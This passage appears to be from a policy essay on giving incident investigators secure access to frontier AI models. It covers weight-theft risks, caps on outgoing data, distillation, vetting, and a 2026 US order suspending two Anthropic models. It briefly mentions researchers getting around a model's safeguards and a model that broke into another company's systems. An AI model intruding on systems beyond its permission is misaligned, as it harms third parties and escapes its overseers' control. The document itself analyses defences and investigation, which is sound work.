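- access persistence, where someone can still get in after their permission has ended

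The paper treats weaponisation, the use of a model to do real-world harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks. Its summary refers to six types of access, although the full matrix has eight. The four below matter most to an investigator.

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading weights and internals | Changing weights and internals | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
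| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Safeguard bypass | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | Not rated | High | Not rated |

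A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. It doesn't mean the harm is likely. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say some of the threats are still hypothetical.

The ratings also don't distinguish between ways of providing the same access. Reading weights gets one theft rating, whether an investigator takes home a copy or runs approved code on the developer's servers. Similarly, changing weights is very dangerous if the altered model could reach customers, but in the dose experiment the investigator would fine-tune separate copies that the developer never puts into service.

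The paper's safeguards address some of these differences. Hurel and colleagues recommend secure enclaves, environments that block exports, logged sessions and personnel screening to protect against theft. They suggest hardware security keys and checking the evaluator's security before access begins to protect against stolen credentials. Credentials should expire automatically, which would be an easy way to stop former evaluators from keeping their access.

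The paper also suggests that developers review evaluators' queries and that evaluators destroy their data afterwards. In an investigation, a neutral custodian should hold the query logs and the data instead.

Google supported the project financially or otherwise, and it has a commercial interest in how much access outsiders get. There is little sign that this led the paper to exaggerate the risks, since it argues against blanket restrictions. Its narrow scope is a more important limitation. It covers only evaluators and researchers to whom a developer has chosen to give access, not regulators or law enforcement, so it cannot settle whether a company may resist a subpoena or an inspection on security grounds. Many of the technical risks would still apply to government access, though, because agencies also lose data.

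### Using the weights without taking a copy

Limiting how much data can leave the developer's building is one way to keep the weights there during an investigation. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over its network, however clever the attack.

Two terabytes of weights are 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Over an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second, copying them would take

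1.6 × 10^13 / 10^10 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

Through a channel that hardware limits to one megabit a second, it would take

1.6 × 10^13 / 10^6 = 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about 185 days

Limiting outgoing data should give the developer plenty of time to notice an attempt to steal model weights. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic already limits outgoing data to protect its weights.

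A thief might be able to compress the weights before copying them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that compression to about one bit per weight is feasible if the thief can retrain the model afterwards. A model with a trillion weights would then take about 12 days to copy at one megabit a second. To restore the copying time to 185 days, the developer would have to lower the transfer cap to about 62,500 bits a second.

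An investigation could work within even that lower limit. The dose experiment produces 4,500 answers of about 1,200 bytes each, or about 5.4 megabytes in total. Sending them would take less than a minute at one megabit a second and about 12 minutes at the lower rate.

An investigator's experiments can run on a separate group of machines that serves nobody else, so the developer can limit that group's output much more tightly than that of its main service. A limit that strict would severely disrupt a data centre serving millions of customers.

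### What an output cap does not stop

A rival can copy many of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. In 2025 OpenAI said DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that someone with ordinary API access might also gradually learn approximate weights or details of the architecture.

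At one megabit a second, nearly 11 gigabytes could leave in a day, enough for about 2.7 billion tokens of text. A speed cap that makes stealing the weights impractical may therefore still allow a lot of distillation. Limiting the total amount of data as well as the speed would be better. A total of 100 megabytes would be ample for the dose experiment's answers and logs, but would hold only about 25 million tokens.

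Any paying customer can attempt distillation, so it is a weak reason to single out investigators. The risk is greater if an investigator can see the model's full written reasoning or use a version without safeguards. In that case, a developer could reasonably keep those outputs on its own premises.

Valuable know-how can be much smaller than any of these files. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's approach to the techniques that improve AI systems. They point out that a visitor could learn some of these from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Limiting a network connection or having a supervisor watch for copied files does not prevent that.

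One recommended safeguard is to divide information so that few people see the whole of a valuable method. Investigators could do the same, but their team still needs someone who can combine what each member learns, or it may miss a cause that involves several parts of the system.

A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, so the developer still needs guards and searches. It also doesn't prevent tampering, so investigators should work on copies and compare cryptographic hashes of the originals taken before and after the examination.

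### Where the objection succeeds

There is a strong security case against giving investigators or a government agency their own copy of a frontier model's weights, because the copy would create a permanent risk and they would rarely need it.

The security objection is also valid for investigators with poor security who never hold weights. Transcripts can contain customers' secrets or instructions for an attack, and a stolen access key can let a thief use a model without safeguards. Investigators who can't protect such material should work only on the developer's premises and equipment until they can.

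The security objection is much weaker against supervised work on the developer's own systems. The weights stay behind the same defences, the developer can limit how much data leaves, and guards can stop visitors from carrying out equipment. What visitors learn still poses some risk, but the developer accepts a similar risk with its employees. METR's investigators at OpenAI learned a great deal about the attack on Hugging Face without direct access to the company's systems.

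Refusing access also carries security risks, so a security assessment that considers only the danger of letting investigators in is incomplete. If nobody finds out why a model broke into another company's systems, the developer may train the next one the same way.

### Personal and hazardous training data

Training data pose different risks from weights. A single leaked document can do harm if it contains someone's medical history or instructions for making a weapon, and someone could copy it out over even a very slow connection.

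The developer can reduce this risk by running searches on its own machines and showing only short passages around each match, with names removed. An investigator looking for wrong doses needs to see the drug and the dose, but not the patient's identity. If a passage is too dangerous to show widely, one cleared specialist could read it and tell the rest of the team whether it is relevant to the cause.

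Some training data may be illegal to possess. For example, an investigator who knowingly kept copies of child sexual abuse images from a dataset could commit a crime. This risk is a good reason not to take the dataset away, but it doesn't justify preventing anyone from checking it, since software can compare files with the fingerprints of known illegal images without showing the images to the investigator.

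An automatic filter that redacts every sensitive passage may also remove the cause of the incident. Investigators should be able to see how much the filter removed and ask a cleared specialist to check a random sample of the removed passages.

### Vetting investigators before an incident

Developers and governments have good reason to check investigators' backgrounds. The draft from Thiergart and colleagues would assign everyone one of five sensitivity levels. Applicants would complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and those seeking the two highest levels would also be interviewed. They would be checked again every 13 to 18 months, and people with the deepest access would accept restrictions on later employment.

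Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting has limits and that companies may need the government's help to meet their standard. Full government clearance can take months. By then, a developer would have deleted its ordinary 30-day logs unless ordered to keep them. It would be better to have a list of cleared investigators before anything goes wrong. The list would include interpretability researchers, security engineers and specialists in fields such as medicine.

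The developer shouldn't control that list, or it could use a background check to exclude a critic. A public body could vet investigators and let the developer object for stated reasons, as OpenAI could in the copyright cases.

The US government security catalogue that underlies the draft lists citizenship and nationality among the possible criteria for screening outside developers of critical components. A government might reasonably worry that another state could pressure its own citizens, particularly those with family there. But nationality is a crude guide to that risk, because a ban on foreigners would exclude a carefully vetted British specialist and admit an unvetted American.

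### Who could have investigated Anthropic in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign-national employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers.

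The order followed reports that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstrated abilities were already widely available from other models. The government did not publish the order, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls its breadth unprecedented.

Suppose one of these models had caused a serious incident on June 13. An American investigator could probably have examined it, since US citizens were not covered. An American nonprofit would have had to leave its foreign staff out of any work with the model. Britain's AI Security Institute could not have run it without a US licence, and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, who might have known the most about the fault, could not have helped with new experiments. (US export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens, but Anthropic's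 summary of the order mentions no such exception.)

Reading old transcripts might still have been lawful. Harvard Law Review notes that the order targeted the models and did not refer to individual outputs. Investigators of any nationality could perhaps have used the transcripts to establish what happened, but only some could have tested the models to find out why.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. A letter of June 30 ended the requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News (2026), and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, says that Mythos 5 remained confined to approved US organisations. But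 Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August on a test it had run with Mythos 5, so at least one foreign body had used the model, though perhaps before the order.

The order may have exceeded the department's powers. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

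The government would probably find it easier to defend a ban on sending weights abroad than a ban on remote use, because a copy of the file would leave the country. Structured access therefore has a legal advantage for foreign investigators as well as a security advantage for developers. But the legal advantage is uncertain until a court or Congress decides whether remote use counts as an export.

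A similar order today could also conflict with European law. If the US government prohibited access that the European Commission had demanded under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the developer would risk an EU fine if it refused access and US penalties if it granted it. The Commission could appoint American experts, but an investigation into harm to Europeans would then depend on whom the US government allowed to take part.

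The June 26 exemption suggests a way to prevent this. It covered named organisations and their foreign employees, so the department had accepted that it could trust an organisation to manage its own staff. Future orders could exempt vetted investigators and allied governments' testing institutes in the same way from the start, provided they work on the developer's systems and take no weights away.
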